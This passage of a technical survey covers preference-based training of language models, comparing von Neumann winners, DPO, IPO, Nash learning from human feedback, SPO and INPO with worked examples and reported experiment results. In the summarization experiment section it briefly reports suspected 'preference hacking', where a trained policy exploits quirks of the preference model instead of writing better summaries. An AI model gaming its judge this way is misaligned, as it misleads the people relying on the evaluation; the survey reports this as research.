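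In the other example, people's answers are noisy but the link function is unknown. The first outcome beats the second with probability 0.7, the second beats the third with probability 0.8, and the first beats the third with probability 0.903. The logistic function explains these numbers with rewards of 0.847, 0 and −1.386. Another link function, made of straight lines, explains them with rewards of 0.2, 0 and −0.3. If action a leads to the first outcome with probability 0.61 and to the third with probability 0.39, its average reward is −0.02 in the first case and 0.005 in the second. The best action is b under one link function and a under the other. (The paper prints the two probabilities the other way round, which would make b the best action in both cases.)

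The disagreement in this second example is slight and arises only if the first outcome's probability is between about 0.60 and 0.62, compared with between 1/3 and 2/3 in the flat case.

The von Neumann winner avoids the ambiguity because it depends only on the win probabilities. In the second example, a beats b with probability 0.61 × 0.7 + 0.39 × 0.2 = 0.505, so a is the winner. But if the true link function is logistic, b has the higher average reward. Finding the von Neumann winner and maximizing average reward can therefore conflict even when a utility exists. Wang and colleagues state that the two goals coincide for utility-based preferences if transitions are deterministic.

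### A game on two copies of the environment

For general preferences, Wang and colleagues adopt the von Neumann winner as their goal. They credit Dudík and colleagues and mention the concept's earlier history as a maximal lottery. Later in 2023, Munos and colleagues studied the corresponding game for language models. *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment* (2024) also cites Dudík and colleagues for this goal.

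To find the winner, Wang and colleagues construct a *Markov game*, a Markov decision process with more than one player. Each of the two players acts in its own independent copy of the original environment. At the end of an episode, the first player receives the probability that a person prefers its trajectory, and the second receives one minus that probability. Each player sees only its own copy. Otherwise, it might learn to react to the other player's moves, which would be useless in the original environment, where there is no opponent. With this restriction, the strategies available to each player are exactly the policies of the original problem. In a Nash equilibrium, both players therefore use a von Neumann winner.

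The game is easier to solve if people judge only the final states, such as where a robot ends up rather than how it got there. Each player then faces a Markov decision process with fixed transition probabilities and a reward only at the last step. The reward for each final state changes from episode to episode with the opponent's behavior. Algorithms with low regret already exist for such *adversarial* Markov decision processes. Wang and colleagues run two of them against each other and reward the one whose final state wins the comparison, which extends sparring from single choices to whole episodes.

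The number of episodes this takes depends on the regret of the two algorithms. With finitely many states and actions, one existing algorithm has regret of order √(S²AH³T), so about S²AH³/ε² episodes are enough for an error of ε, and halving the error takes four times as many. For environments with infinitely many states and a linear structure, the best cited algorithm has regret proportional to T^(6/7), so halving the error takes 128 times as many episodes. Each episode needs only one comparison, and both algorithms are computationally efficient.

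Storing the whole history in the state would make any preference depend only on the final state, but the number of states would then grow exponentially with episode length. For preferences over entire trajectories, Wang and colleagues instead adapt an existing algorithm for games in which players see only part of the state. The algorithm keeps every model of the transitions and preferences that explains the data nearly as well as the best one, and uses these models to choose which policies to try next. For many common types of environment, the number of episodes it needs again grows like 1/ε². This guarantee limits only the amount of data, whereas the one for the final-state case also limits computation.

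## 2023: Nash learning from human feedback

Munos and colleagues applied the von Neumann winner to language models in 2023. They train one network to predict which of two responses people prefer, then train a language model to win at least half the time against any other policy, according to that network's predictions. They call this *Nash learning from human feedback* (NLHF). Two other methods from the same year, DPO and IPO, also use no separate reward model. However, DPO assumes the Bradley-Terry model, and IPO measures each response against a fixed opponent.

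### DPO and the Bradley-Terry model

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, start from the usual RLHF objective, with a KL penalty of strength τ. Write π(y) for the policy's probability of giving response y to a prompt, and ref(y) for the reference policy's. For a reward function r, the best policy is

π(y) = ref(y) e^(r(y)/τ) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Nobody can calculate Z in practice, because it is a sum over all possible responses. But solving for the reward gives

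r(y) = τ log(π(y)/ref(y)) + τ log Z,

and the Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards, so Z cancels:

p(a beats b) = σ(τ log(π(a)/ref(a)) − τ log(π(b)/ref(b))).

DPO adjusts π until this formula makes people's recorded choices as likely as possible. It needs no reinforcement learning. In a test on Reddit posts, human raters preferred DPO's summaries to those of an ordinary RLHF model 58% of the time.

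*A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2023) proves that DPO has the same optimal policy as RLHF with a fitted Bradley-Terry reward model, even if people's preferences don't follow that model. DPO therefore shares the reward model's tendency to favor Borda winners.

Near-certain preferences cause another problem. If a always beats b, the Bradley-Terry model needs an infinite difference in reward, and DPO's best policy never gives response b, however large τ is. A small sample can produce the same result by chance. If a beats b with probability 0.8, three comparisons will all favor a about half the time (0.8³ ≈ 0.51), and DPO's best policy for that data would never give b. Azar and colleagues think ordinary RLHF is less affected because developers regularize the reward model, which keeps its rewards finite.

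### IPO and the fixed opponent

Let q be a response's probability of beating another response from the training data. Under the Bradley-Terry model, RLHF and DPO in effect maximize the average of log(q/(1 − q)). On this scale, an increase from 0.98 to 0.99 counts as much as one from 0.50 to 0.67. Azar and colleagues propose maximizing q itself, still with the KL penalty, and call the method *identity preference optimization* (IPO). Its best policy is

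π(y) = ref(y) e^(q(y)/τ) / Z,

where q(y) is the average win probability of y against the policy that generated the data.

Suppose again that a always beats b, and that both the data policy and the reference policy choose each of them half the time. Then q(a) is 0.75, q(b) is 0.25, and IPO plays a with probability σ(0.5/τ). This is 0.62 for τ = 1 and 0.99 for τ = 0.1, so the penalty works as intended. Like DPO, IPO can learn directly from recorded pairs. For a winner w and a loser l, it minimizes

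[log(π(w)/ref(w)) − log(π(l)/ref(l)) − 1/(2τ)]²,

which gives the difference between the two logarithms a finite target.

IPO doesn't assume a utility, but it still gives each response a single number, q(y). In Brandt's cycle, where A beats B with probability 0.6, B beats C with 0.8 and C beats A with 0.6, B has the best win rate against equally frequent opponents. With a small penalty and a uniform reference policy, IPO would almost always choose B, even though B usually loses to A. In NLHF, which all seven IPO authors also worked on, the opponent can choose A.

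### The objective

For two policies π and π′, let P(π beats π′) be the probability that π's response wins, averaged over prompts and over the responses each policy gives. NLHF looks for the policy that solves

max over π, min over π′, of P(π beats π′).

This is the contextual dueling bandit game under other names:

| Dueling bandits | NLHF |
|---|---|
| Context | Prompt |
| Arm | Response |
| Preference matrix | Preference model |
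| Von Neumann winner | Nash equilibrium |

The highest win probability a player can guarantee is exactly 1/2, by the minimax argument in the section on the von Neumann winner. A policy that solves the problem is therefore a contextual von Neumann winner.

If all policies are available, the guarantee also holds for each prompt separately. If the policy lost on average to some response to one prompt, a rival policy could give that response there and copy the original policy on all other prompts, where the two would tie. The rival would then win overall, which contradicts the guarantee. A real network cannot represent every policy, so the per-prompt guarantee holds only approximately in practice.

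### A network in place of the matrix

With a vocabulary of 32,000 *tokens* (words or pieces of words), there are about 10^225 possible responses of 50 tokens. A learner can't estimate a matrix of that size entry by entry, so it has to generalize from the pairs it has seen. Munos and colleagues prompt a language model with a text and two summaries and ask which summary is better. They convert one of the model's outputs into a number between 0 and 1 and train the model on people's choices. With unlimited data and a flexible enough network, this number would be the share of people who prefer the first summary. The method assumes no relationship between different pairs, so the model can represent cycles. The theory requires the probabilities for the two orders of a pair to add up to 1, but a network that processes one summary before the other doesn't automatically ensure this.

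Reward models also depend on which policy generated the training data, which Munos and colleagues see as another disadvantage. If the policy gives some responses more often than others, a Bradley-Terry fit ranks responses by their win rate against that policy instead of their Borda score, so a change in the policy can change the ranking. We can calculate this for Brandt's cycle:

| Share of A, B and C in the data | Win rates of A, B and C | Highest reward |
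|---|---|---|
| 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 0.50, 0.57, 0.43 | B |
| 0.1, 0.8, 0.1 | 0.57, 0.52, 0.27 | A |
| 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.50, 0.45, 0.55 | C |
| 0.1, 0.1, 0.8 | 0.43, 0.73, 0.48 | B |

Developers often train a model in several rounds, collecting new comparisons from the latest version each time. If they refitted the reward model only to the new data, the policy in this example would move from B to A to C and back to B. A perfect preference model would give the same three win probabilities in every round, so developers could keep it and add new data. But a real one is less accurate on kinds of responses that are rare in its training data.

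Even when the Bradley-Terry model is exactly right, maximizing reward can differ from maximizing the chance of winning. In the first section's example, arms A, B and C had scores of log 9, log 2 and 0. Suppose that a policy must play C twice as often as A. Playing A with probability 1/3 and C with probability 2/3 gives an average score of 0.73, compared with 0.69 for always playing B. But B beats this mixture with probability 1/3 × 2/11 + 2/3 × 2/3 ≈ 0.505. Without the restriction, A would be best by either measure. Munos and colleagues point out that a KL penalty can act as a soft restriction of this kind.

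### Three types of people

Munos and colleagues argue that the equilibrium can also represent a divided population better than a reward model. In their example, each of three types of people has one firm preference and chooses at random between all other pairs:

| Type | Share of the population | Firm preference |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/3 − ε | B over A |
| 2 | 1/3 + ε/2 | A over C |
| 3 | 1/3 + ε/2 | C over B |

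The random choices cancel out, so the margin for each pair equals the share of the type with a firm preference about it. B beats A, A beats C and C beats B. In a cycle of three arms, each arm's weight in the von Neumann winner is proportional to the margin between the other two, which gives

A: 1/3 + ε/2, B: 1/3 + ε/2, C: 1/3 − ε.

A reward model fitted to equally many comparisons of each pair ranks the responses by their total wins, which are 1 + 3ε/4 for A, 1 − 3ε/4 for B and 1 for C. A policy that maximizes this reward always chooses A if ε is positive and always B if ε is negative. A small change in the population can therefore replace one response with another completely, while the equilibrium barely changes:

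| ε | Equilibrium weights of A, B and C | Reward optimum |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.343, 0.343, 0.313 | always A |
| −0.02 | 0.323, 0.323, 0.353 | always B |

The contrast is less sharp in practice because RLHF also has a KL penalty. With a uniform reference policy and τ = 0.05, the value that Munos and colleagues later chose for their RLHF baseline, RLHF would play A, B and C with probabilities of about 0.47, 0.21 and 0.32 when ε is 0.02. When ε is −0.02, the probabilities of A and B swap. RLHF's policy still shifts more than the equilibrium does, but it doesn't jump.

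The equilibrium is stable here because the margins are large. In the earlier cycle, with margins of only 0.02, a small change in preferences moved the weights much further. The weights match the sizes of the three groups by coincidence. C's weight equals the share of type 1, whose members have no firm preference about C. If more people of this type joined the population, the policy would give response C more often, even though their distinguishing preference is for B over A.

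### The regularized game

A preference model is most reliable for responses similar to those in its training data, and a developer may also want to stay close to a policy that is known to be safe. Munos and colleagues therefore add the usual KL penalty to the game. The first player now receives

P(π beats π′) − τ KL(π, ref) + τ KL(π′, ref).

Each player's payoff falls with its own distance from the reference policy and rises with its opponent's. The two payoffs still add up to 1, so each player receives 1/2 in equilibrium.

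The penalty also makes the equilibrium unique. Suppose that π₁ and π₂ were different equilibrium policies. Each guarantees a payoff of at least 1/2, so both score exactly 1/2 against π₁, and no policy can score more. A policy that uses each of them half the time has a win probability against π₁ equal to the average of theirs, but its KL divergence from the reference policy is strictly below their average. It would therefore score more than 1/2 against π₁, which is a contradiction. Munos and colleagues prove uniqueness with a more general theorem from 1965, but their proof relies on the same curvature of the KL divergence. Without the penalty, duplicate responses can lead to many equilibria.

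In return, the equilibrium may lose to some responses. Against a fixed opponent, the best reply has the same form as the best policies for RLHF and IPO, with the win probability as the reward. In equilibrium the policy is the best reply to itself:

π(y) = ref(y) e^(p(y beats π)/τ) / Z.

Suppose there are only two responses, a beats b with probability 0.8, and the reference policy plays a with probability 0.1 and b with probability 0.9. Against any mixture of the two, a's win probability is 0.3 higher than b's. The equilibrium odds of a against b are therefore (0.1/0.9) × e^(0.3/τ). For τ = 0.1, they are about 2.23 to 1, so a has a weight of 0.69. An opponent that always plays a would beat this policy most of the time:

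| Penalty τ | Weight of a | Policy's chance against a |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.13 | 24% |
| 0.2 | 0.33 | 30% |
| 0.1 | 0.69 | 41% |
| 0.05 | 0.98 | 49% |

Without a penalty, the policy would always play a and tie. With τ = 0.1, a player who switched from the equilibrium to always playing a would gain 0.09 in win probability but incur 0.13 more in penalties.

For any response y, the definition of the equilibrium implies

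p(y beats π) ≤ 1/2 + τ log(1/ref(y)).

The limit is weak for long responses because the reference policy gives each of them a tiny probability. For example, the reference policy might give each token of a 50-token summary a probability of 1/2. Even with τ = 0.008, the value used in the NLHF experiments, the limit then guarantees only that the summary beats the equilibrium at most 78% of the time.

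### Nash-MD

Sparring finds an equilibrium only on average, while the current strategies can keep circling. Munos and colleagues introduce an algorithm, *Nash-MD*, whose current policy converges. The letters stand for *mirror descent*, a family of methods closely related to multiplicative weights. With a step size of η, each step has two parts:

1. Move the current policy towards the reference policy by forming the mixture mix(y), which is proportional to π(y)^(1−ητ) × ref(y)^(ητ).
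2. Find the policy that maximizes η P(π beats mix) − KL(π, mix).

This is again a reward with a KL penalty, where mix takes the place of the reference policy and the win probability against mix is the reward. The solution is therefore

new π(y) = mix(y) e^(η p(y beats mix)) / Z.

Like Nash-MD, multiplicative weights favors responses that do well against the current opponent. Adding only a pull towards the reference policy gives *online mirror descent* for the regularized game, in which the opponent is still the current policy. Nash-MD includes this pull but also changes the opponent to a mixture of the current and reference policies.

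The pull changes the rock-paper-scissors example from the section on sparring. The following table starts from the same strategy and uses the same effective step size, with τ = 0.2 and a uniform reference policy:

| Round | Rock, paper, scissors | Best reply's chance, Nash-MD | Best reply's chance, multiplicative weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500, 0.300, 0.200 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| 3 | 0.398, 0.382, 0.220 | 0.59 | 0.63 |
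| 8 | 0.298, 0.382, 0.320 | 0.54 | 0.69 |
| 15 | 0.328, 0.325, 0.347 | 0.51 | 0.72 |
| 20 | 0.338, 0.329, 0.333 | 0.50 | 0.68 |

The strategy still circles, but the circles shrink. This example is favorable because the reference policy is the equilibrium. With a different reference policy, Nash-MD would approach the regularized equilibrium, which could lose to some moves.

To prove convergence, Munos and colleagues track the KL divergence from the regularized equilibrium π* to the current policy:

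1. Mixing in the reference policy shrinks this divergence by a factor of 1 − ητ, apart from an added term of ητ [KL(π*, ref) − KL(mix, ref)].
2. The improvement step adds at most η [1/2 − P(π* beats mix)] + 2η².
3. Together, the added terms are η times 1/2 minus the payoff of π* against mix in the regularized game, plus 2η². The equilibrium receives at least 1/2 against every policy, so only 2η² can be positive.

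The third part works because the opponent is the mixture, so the penalties and the win probability refer to the same pair of policies. The result is

KL(π*, new π) ≤ (1 − ητ) KL(π*, π) + 2η².

With a fixed η, the last term could keep the policy at some distance from the equilibrium. Munos and colleagues therefore let the step size shrink as 2/(τ(t + 2)), which gives

KL(π*, π after T steps) ≤ 8/(τ²(T + 1)).

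The bound doesn't depend on the number of possible responses, which matters when there are 10^225 of them. But for τ = 0.008 the bound equals 125,000/(T + 1), or about 12.5 after 10,000 steps, which is too large to constrain the policy much. Later algorithms have faster convergence rates.

The theorem also assumes that the algorithm is given every exact win probability. Kaufmann and colleagues also note that Munos and colleagues treat the preference model as known. The bound is therefore on the number of computation steps, whereas regret bounds for dueling bandits measure the loss incurred while learning from duels.

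### From the theorem to a language model

Convergence of the current policy, or *last-iterate convergence*, is especially useful for large models because the average policy is impractical to store and run. A model with a billion parameters at two bytes each takes up 2 gigabytes, so storing the policies from 10,000 steps would take 20 terabytes. Playing the average policy would then require loading one of these copies at random for each response. Nash-MD needs only the current policy and the reference policy.

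A language model cannot carry out the update exactly, because it would require a sum over all responses. Munos and colleagues instead use a version based on gradients. In each step, it

1. draws a prompt,
2. generates a response y from the current policy and a response y′ from a mixture of the current and reference policies,
3. asks the preference model for the probability that y beats y′,
4. makes y more likely if p(y beats y′) − 1/2 − τ log(π(y)/ref(y)) is positive, and less likely if it is negative.

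A parameter β between 0 and 1 sets the reference policy's share in the mixture. At β = 0, the model plays against itself (*self-play*), and at β = 1 it learns a best response to the fixed reference policy. The model mixes the two policies' probabilities one token at a time, which only approximates the distribution given by mixing the probabilities of complete responses. Munos and colleagues leave studying the effect of this approximation to future work.

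The experiments also keep β fixed, while its counterpart in the theorem, ητ, falls to about 0.0002 after 10,000 steps. A policy that converges under a fixed β is a best reply to a mixture, so it is generally not the equilibrium.

If people are available during training, their choice between y and y′ can replace the preference model's output. The program then learns directly from duels, as a dueling bandit algorithm does.

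### The summarization experiment

Munos and colleagues tested the method on TL;DR, a dataset of Reddit posts with summaries. They trained a preference model and a reward model of the same size, about three billion parameters, on 92,820 human comparisons. The preference model predicted people's choices in a test set with a peak accuracy of about 78%, compared with about 76% for the reward model. A smaller language model, fine-tuned on written summaries, was both the starting point and the reference policy for each method, and each training run lasted 10,000 steps.

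PaLM 2 Large, a much larger language model, acted as the judge in place of people. It compared 2,000 pairs of summaries for every pair of models, so the sampling error is at most 2.3 percentage points. The models won the following shares of their duels:

| Training method | β | Against RLHF | Against the starting model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 0 | 48.9% | 98.3% |
| Nash-MD | 0.125 | 59.8% | 98.2% |
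| Nash-MD | 0.25 | 51.9% | 98.9% |
| Nash-MD | 0.375 | 56.1% | 98.7% |
| Nash-MD | 0.5 | 50.1% | 98.5% |
| Nash-MD | 0.625 | 43.6% | 98.2% |
| Nash-MD | 0.75 | 28.4% | 96.5% |
| Best response | 1 | 14.8% | 94.3% |

Nash-MD with β = 0.125 beat all 13 other models in the comparison, which makes it the Condorcet winner. However, the results don't change smoothly with β. The dip at 0.25 is larger than sampling error would explain, so differences between training runs may account for part of the ranking.

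The best-response model was trained specifically to beat the starting model, yet the RLHF model beat the starting model more often, in 99.0% of duels. Munos and colleagues suspect "preference hacking", in which a policy exploits peculiarities of the preference model instead of writing better summaries. They also tried averaging the parameters of past models, which needs fewer resources than averaging the policies. The four versions of this method won between 32% and 51% of their duels against RLHF.

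The results were more favorable when judged by the small preference model used in training. With the KL penalty included, Nash-MD with β = 0.125 beat RLHF 76.9% of the time, and self-play beat RLHF 74.1% of the time. Self-play lost this advantage when PaLM 2 was the judge. The penalty explains some of the difference, since only the small model's measure includes it, but the policies may also have overfit to the small model.

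Munos and colleagues warn that the experiment does not show that NLHF is superior to RLHF. The two methods learned from different models, so the comparison depends on how good each model was. The researchers also did not tune either method extensively. The experiment shows that NLHF can work on a real language task, but not how much of the 59.8% comes from seeking an equilibrium and how much from a more accurate model of people's choices.

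### Links to dueling bandits

Munos et al. mention dueling bandits once, as the problem that dueling reinforcement learning generalizes. They cite Novoseller et al. and Pacchiano et al. for dueling reinforcement learning. They cite neither Dudík et al. nor Yue et al. They cite von Neumann's 1928 paper for the existence of an equilibrium.

"Nash Learning from Human Feedback" takes its methods mainly from research on games. Its convergence proof uses a lemma from a 2020 paper by Munos and others on games with hidden information. Its list of related methods for finding equilibria includes a 2022 paper, also co-written by Munos, on a program that mastered the board game Stratego.

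Two papers that Munos and colleagues did cite could have led them to dueling bandits, because both describe the von Neumann winner and credit Dudík and colleagues. One is by Wang and colleagues, and Munos and colleagues describe it as related to their own work. The other is the DPO paper, in which Rafailov and colleagues distinguish their problem from contextual dueling bandits. A bandit algorithm receives new preferences as it learns, while DPO usually learns from a fixed set.

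It is unclear from the references whether Munos and colleagues arrived at the objective independently. They knew of Wang and colleagues' version, and Kaufmann and colleagues describe NLHF as taking up the problem Wang and colleagues introduced. NLHF added the KL penalty, an algorithm with last-iterate convergence for the penalized game, and a test on a language model.

Daniele Calandriello and Michal Valko, who co-wrote the NLHF paper, later helped make the connection explicit. In *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, Tiapkin, Calandriello and colleagues (2025) credit Dudík and colleagues with proposing the approach that Munos and colleagues later named NLHF. Tiapkin and colleagues also describe training a language model on preferences as a contextual dueling bandit and call the equilibrium of the penalized game a regularized von Neumann winner.

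## 2024: training one policy against itself

Sparring requires two learners. For language models, this means keeping two large networks in memory and training them against each other, which is often unstable. Swamy, Dann and colleagues (2024), in *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, proved that one learner is enough if it plays against its own current policy. Their method, *Self-Play Preference Optimization* (SPO), looks for the von Neumann winner, which they call the minimax winner. (A later method for language models, SPPO, has the same full name.)

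### Why one learner is enough

Two copies of the same no-regret algorithm play against each other, as in sparring. In round t, the left copy plays a distribution p(t) over policies and the right copy plays q(t). M(π, ρ) is the average margin of π over ρ. We assume for now that each copy learns how every policy would have done against its opponent's distribution.

1. Both copies start from the same distribution, so p(1) = q(1).
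2. With policy π, the left copy would have scored M(π, q(t)) in round t. The right copy would have scored −M(p(t), π), which equals M(π, p(t)) because swapping sides changes the sign of a margin. If p(t) = q(t), the two scores are the same for every π.
3. Two copies of an algorithm that have seen the same scores choose the same next distribution. Therefore p(2) = q(2), and the same follows for every later round. (If the algorithm uses random numbers, the copies can share them.)
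4. The right copy is redundant, so the left copy can play against p(t) instead.
5. This single learner ties with itself in every round, so its total score is zero. By its no-regret guarantee, no fixed policy would have scored more than R in total against p(1), …, p(T).
6. Dividing by T, no policy has a margin above R/T over the average of the T distributions. That average is an approximate von Neumann winner.

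(Swamy and colleagues state the error as 2R/T because they add what both players could gain by deviating.) The two-learner proof needed both guarantees because adding them canceled the left learner's total score. Here that score is zero from the start, so one guarantee is enough.

The rock-paper-scissors example from the section on sparring already worked this way, since the two learners' strategies never differed. But the theorem covers only the average strategy, and in that example the current strategy kept circling.

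In a real duel, the learner draws two policies from the same distribution and sees only one result, which counts as +1 for the winner and −1 for the loser. Dividing each policy's score by its probability of being drawn makes the estimate correct on average, much as in Dueling-EXP3. The estimates from the left and right sides usually differ, so two separate copies of the learner would diverge, but a single learner can use either estimate or a weighted average of both. Swamy and colleagues prove that the error still falls like 1/√T, up to logarithmic factors, when there are finitely many policies.

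They also prove a faster rate, close to 1/T, for problems where one policy beats every other by a margin above some Δ and no margin between the other policies exceeds Δ. This condition is stricter than having a Condorcet winner. In the earlier matrix, where A beats B and C with probability 0.6 and B beats C with probability 0.9, A's margins are 0.2 and B's margin over C is 0.8, so the faster rate doesn't apply.

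### From win rates to rewards

The practical algorithm repeats four steps:

1. Sample several trajectories from the current policy.
2. Compare each trajectory with the others.
3. Score each one by its share of wins minus its share of losses. Seven wins in ten comparisons give a score of 0.4.
4. Pass the scores as rewards to an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm, which updates the policy.

In their experiments, Swamy and colleagues kept a queue of recent trajectories and compared each new trajectory with all of them. They also divided each score equally among the steps of the trajectory, which made learning faster without changing which policy is best.

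SPO gives the learner a numerical score for each trajectory without using a reward model. This score depends on the current policy, whereas a reward model gives a trajectory the same score whatever the policy does. Suppose a policy plays rock, paper and scissors with probabilities 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. Paper then has an average score of 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7. If the probabilities change to 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8, paper's score falls to −0.7, so no fixed score for paper could be right in both cases. SPO also doesn't assume that the preferences come from a utility function.

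The difference shrinks if developers keep refitting a reward model to comparisons from the latest policy. Swamy and colleagues acknowledge that RLHF or DPO might then find the von Neumann winner on average.

For multi-step tasks, the paper's theorem uses a separate no-regret learner for every possible history of an episode. With H steps and A actions, the error after T rounds is of order H√(log(A)/T). A neural network can only approximate this procedure. The theorem also applies to a mixture of all past policies, whereas the practical algorithm returns the policy that performed best on validation data.

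### Experiments with simulated preferences

Swamy and colleagues compared SPO with a strong form of reward modeling, which fitted a Bradley-Terry reward model to comparisons of whole trajectories and kept updating it during training. Both methods used the same reinforcement learning algorithm and the same policy networks, so they differed only in how they computed rewards. Computer programs, not people, supplied all the preferences.

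**Transitive preferences.** In simulated robot-control tasks, the trajectory with the higher true reward always won the comparison. SPO learned about as quickly as the baseline, and sometimes faster. It used one million comparisons and the baseline used 2.5 million, though Swamy and colleagues had not tried to minimize either number. One million is far more than the 700 human comparisons per robotics task that Christiano and colleagues had used, so SPO in this form needs an automated judge.

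The researchers then tested noisy preferences by reversing each answer with some probability. Reversing 20% of answers multiplies every average margin by 0.6, which weakens the signal but doesn't change which trajectories are better. An earlier version of the paper reported that SPO tolerated about 10 percentage points more noise than the baseline. The published version instead found SPO comparable in some environments and noticeably worse in others, and concluded that fitting a model can help when answers are noisy. This is probably because the model combines information from many past comparisons, while SPO scored each trajectory from only 100.

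**Non-Markovian preferences.** In another test, the agent had to collect as much reward as possible in the first three quarters of an episode, but keep its reward in the last quarter below a limit. An agent that behaved the same way throughout could collect at most four times the limit. SPO consistently exceeded this total, while the baseline often struggled to. The baseline's reward model scored each step from the current state and action alone, so it could not represent a rule that changes late in the episode. Because the preferences came from a single score for each whole trajectory, the test shows the weakness of scoring steps separately, not of assuming a utility.

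**Intransitive preferences.** The simplest test had three options and three groups of simulated people. Each group had a preference about only one pair of options, and together their preferences formed a cycle. SPO's average choice frequencies over 50 million training steps almost exactly matched the von Neumann winner for various group sizes. The reward-model baseline always settled on a single option. Updating the reward model more often should in theory have helped, but it made training unstable.

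A second test used a simulated four-legged robot. A trajectory tended to lose to one whose endpoint was up to 45 degrees further around the starting point, so no direction was best. The preferences also rewarded distance from the start, up to a radius of 10. During training, the robot's final positions traced out a circle of about that radius. Swamy and colleagues could not calculate the exact winner here, so this result is only qualitative.

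### What applies to language models

The symmetry proof applies directly to language models because it requires only that swapping two responses reverses the margin. Swamy and colleagues extend it to contexts, which correspond to prompts. Responses to different prompts are not comparable, so a queue no longer works well. Instead, the model generates at least two responses to the same prompt and scores each against the others.

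Swamy and colleagues described this version but did not test it, so their robot experiments don't show whether SPO would improve a language model or how errors in a learned preference model would affect training. SPO also has no penalty for moving away from a reference policy, and its guarantee applies to an average of past policies, which is impractical to use with large models.

### Iterative Nash Policy Optimization

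Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Iterative Nash Policy Optimization*, used a similar no-regret argument to train language models. Their method, INPO, dates from 2024 and solves the regularized game of Munos and colleagues. Against the current policy π(t), a policy π receives

P(π beats π(t)) − τ KL(π, ref).

Switching to the best reply in every round could lead to endless cycling, as with Doubler. INPO instead takes a limited step from the current policy by online mirror descent, which differs from Nash-MD only in that the opponent is the current policy itself:

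new π(y) = π(y)^(1−ητ) × ref(y)^(ητ) × e^(η p(y beats π)) / Z.

Here η is the step size. (The paper writes 1/η for it.)

Zhang and colleagues assume that the logarithm of π(y)/ref(y) always stays between −B and B. They prove that the regret R then grows like √T, which leads to an approximate equilibrium:

1. Over T rounds, no fixed policy π would have received more than R above the learner's total.
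2. The current policy wins half of its duels against itself, so it receives 1/2 − τ KL(π(t), ref) in round t.
3. Averaging over the rounds, π's chance of beating the average policy, minus π's own penalty, is at most 1/2 + R/T minus the average penalty of the past policies.
4. The KL divergence of an average policy is never larger than the average of the divergences. In the regularized game, π's payoff against the average policy is therefore at most 1/2 + R/T.

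The first three steps follow the SPO proof, and the fourth deals with the penalty. Zhang and colleagues also prove that the current policy converges if the step size shrinks over time. Its KL divergence from the equilibrium is then at most 32C²/(τ²(T + 1)), where C is the larger of Bτ and 1.

Like IPO, INPO compares pairs of responses, so it needs neither Z nor the exact win probabilities. For a pair a and b, define

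h(a, b) = log(π(a)/π(b)) − ητ log(ref(a)/ref(b)) − (1 − ητ) log(π(t)(a)/π(t)(b)).

For the exact update, Z cancels and h(a, b) is η times the difference between the two responses' chances of beating the current policy. INPO draws pairs from that policy, asks a judge for the winner w and loser l, and minimizes

[h(w, l) − η/2]².

This needs only the winner of each duel. Because h is the difference between a term for a and a term for b, the least-squares fit averages each response's results over its opponents. The opponents come from the current policy, so this average recovers the response's win probability against that policy, the same information SPO uses as a reward.

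### INPO's results on 2024 models

Zhang and colleagues ran three rounds of INPO on a fine-tuned version of LLaMA-3-8B, which has eight billion parameters. Another model judged the responses during training, either a Bradley-Terry reward model or a preference model that compares two responses directly. They then tested the trained model on two benchmarks, with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge. AlpacaEval 2.0 has 805 questions and compares the model's answers with GPT-4 Turbo's, correcting for length. Arena-Hard has 500 technical problems and compares the model's answers with those of an older GPT-4 model.

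| Training method | Judge in training | AlpacaEval 2.0 win rate | Arena-Hard win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | none | 16.0% | 10.2% |
| Iterative DPO | Reward model | 28.3% | 24.2% |
| Iterative DPO | Preference model | 28.5% | 29.6% |
| SPPO | Preference model | 32.8% | 29.2% |
| INPO | Reward model | 37.6% | 34.7% |
| INPO | Preference model | 42.6% | 37.8% |

INPO did best on both benchmarks, but most of its advantage over iterative DPO does not depend on intransitive preferences. When the reward model was the judge, all training preferences were transitive, but INPO still led iterative DPO by 9.3 points on AlpacaEval and 10.5 on Arena-Hard. Switching to the preference model added 5.0 and 3.1 points. Some of that gain may come from the preference model being more accurate rather than from its ability to represent cycles.

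The advantage was smaller when Zhang and colleagues started from LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct, which had already been through RLHF. INPO scored 41.8% on AlpacaEval, against 39.2% for SPPO and 35.4% for iterative DPO. Its average score on six academic benchmarks barely changed, from 57.8 to 57.9, but its score for following explicit instructions fell from 47.6 to 42.6. In the main experiment, with the preference model as the judge, removing the KL penalty from INPO lowered the AlpacaEval score by only one point.

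The experiments also differ from the theory. The proof of the loss function requires random pairs from the current policy, but Zhang and colleagues had the model generate eight responses per prompt and trained it on only the best and the worst. They found these two with a knockout tournament, which took 11 comparisons instead of the 28 needed to compare every pair.

The convergence bound is also uninformative at these settings, because with τ at about 0.0017 it is at least 2.9 million after three rounds. The step size was fixed at 200, so in the exact update, a 5-point lead in win probability would multiply a response's relative odds by e^10, or about 22,000. A network trained briefly on a sample of pairs moves less than this, but the procedure is still far from the many small steps in the proof. The benchmark results are therefore better evidence that INPO works as a training method than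 that it finds an equilibrium.

Self-play can also produce pairs of responses that differ only in wording. *S-SPPO* (2026) found that policies can degenerate when the preference model gives one response in such a pair a high probability of winning. Its modified version of SPPO removes the training signal for these pairs and reached 47.5% on AlpacaEval 2.0.

### Links to the bandit literature

Swamy and colleagues discuss dueling bandits in detail, crediting Dudík and colleagues with the term "von Neumann winner" and building on the reduction by Wang and colleagues. They acknowledge earlier single-learner methods, including Self-Sparring and the posterior sampling algorithm of Novoseller and colleagues, which needed stronger assumptions about rewards. They describe NLHF as concurrent work.

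Some of their account differs from the original papers. They trace the two-player approach to Yue and colleagues, but Interleaved Filter assumes a total order and doesn't train two learners against each other. They also list Dueling Bandit Gradient Descent among methods that can handle intransitive preferences, although Yue and Joachims assumed a hidden value for every point. Finally, they compare reward modeling to finding a Copeland winner, but their formula adds up margins instead of counting wins, so it gives the Borda winner.

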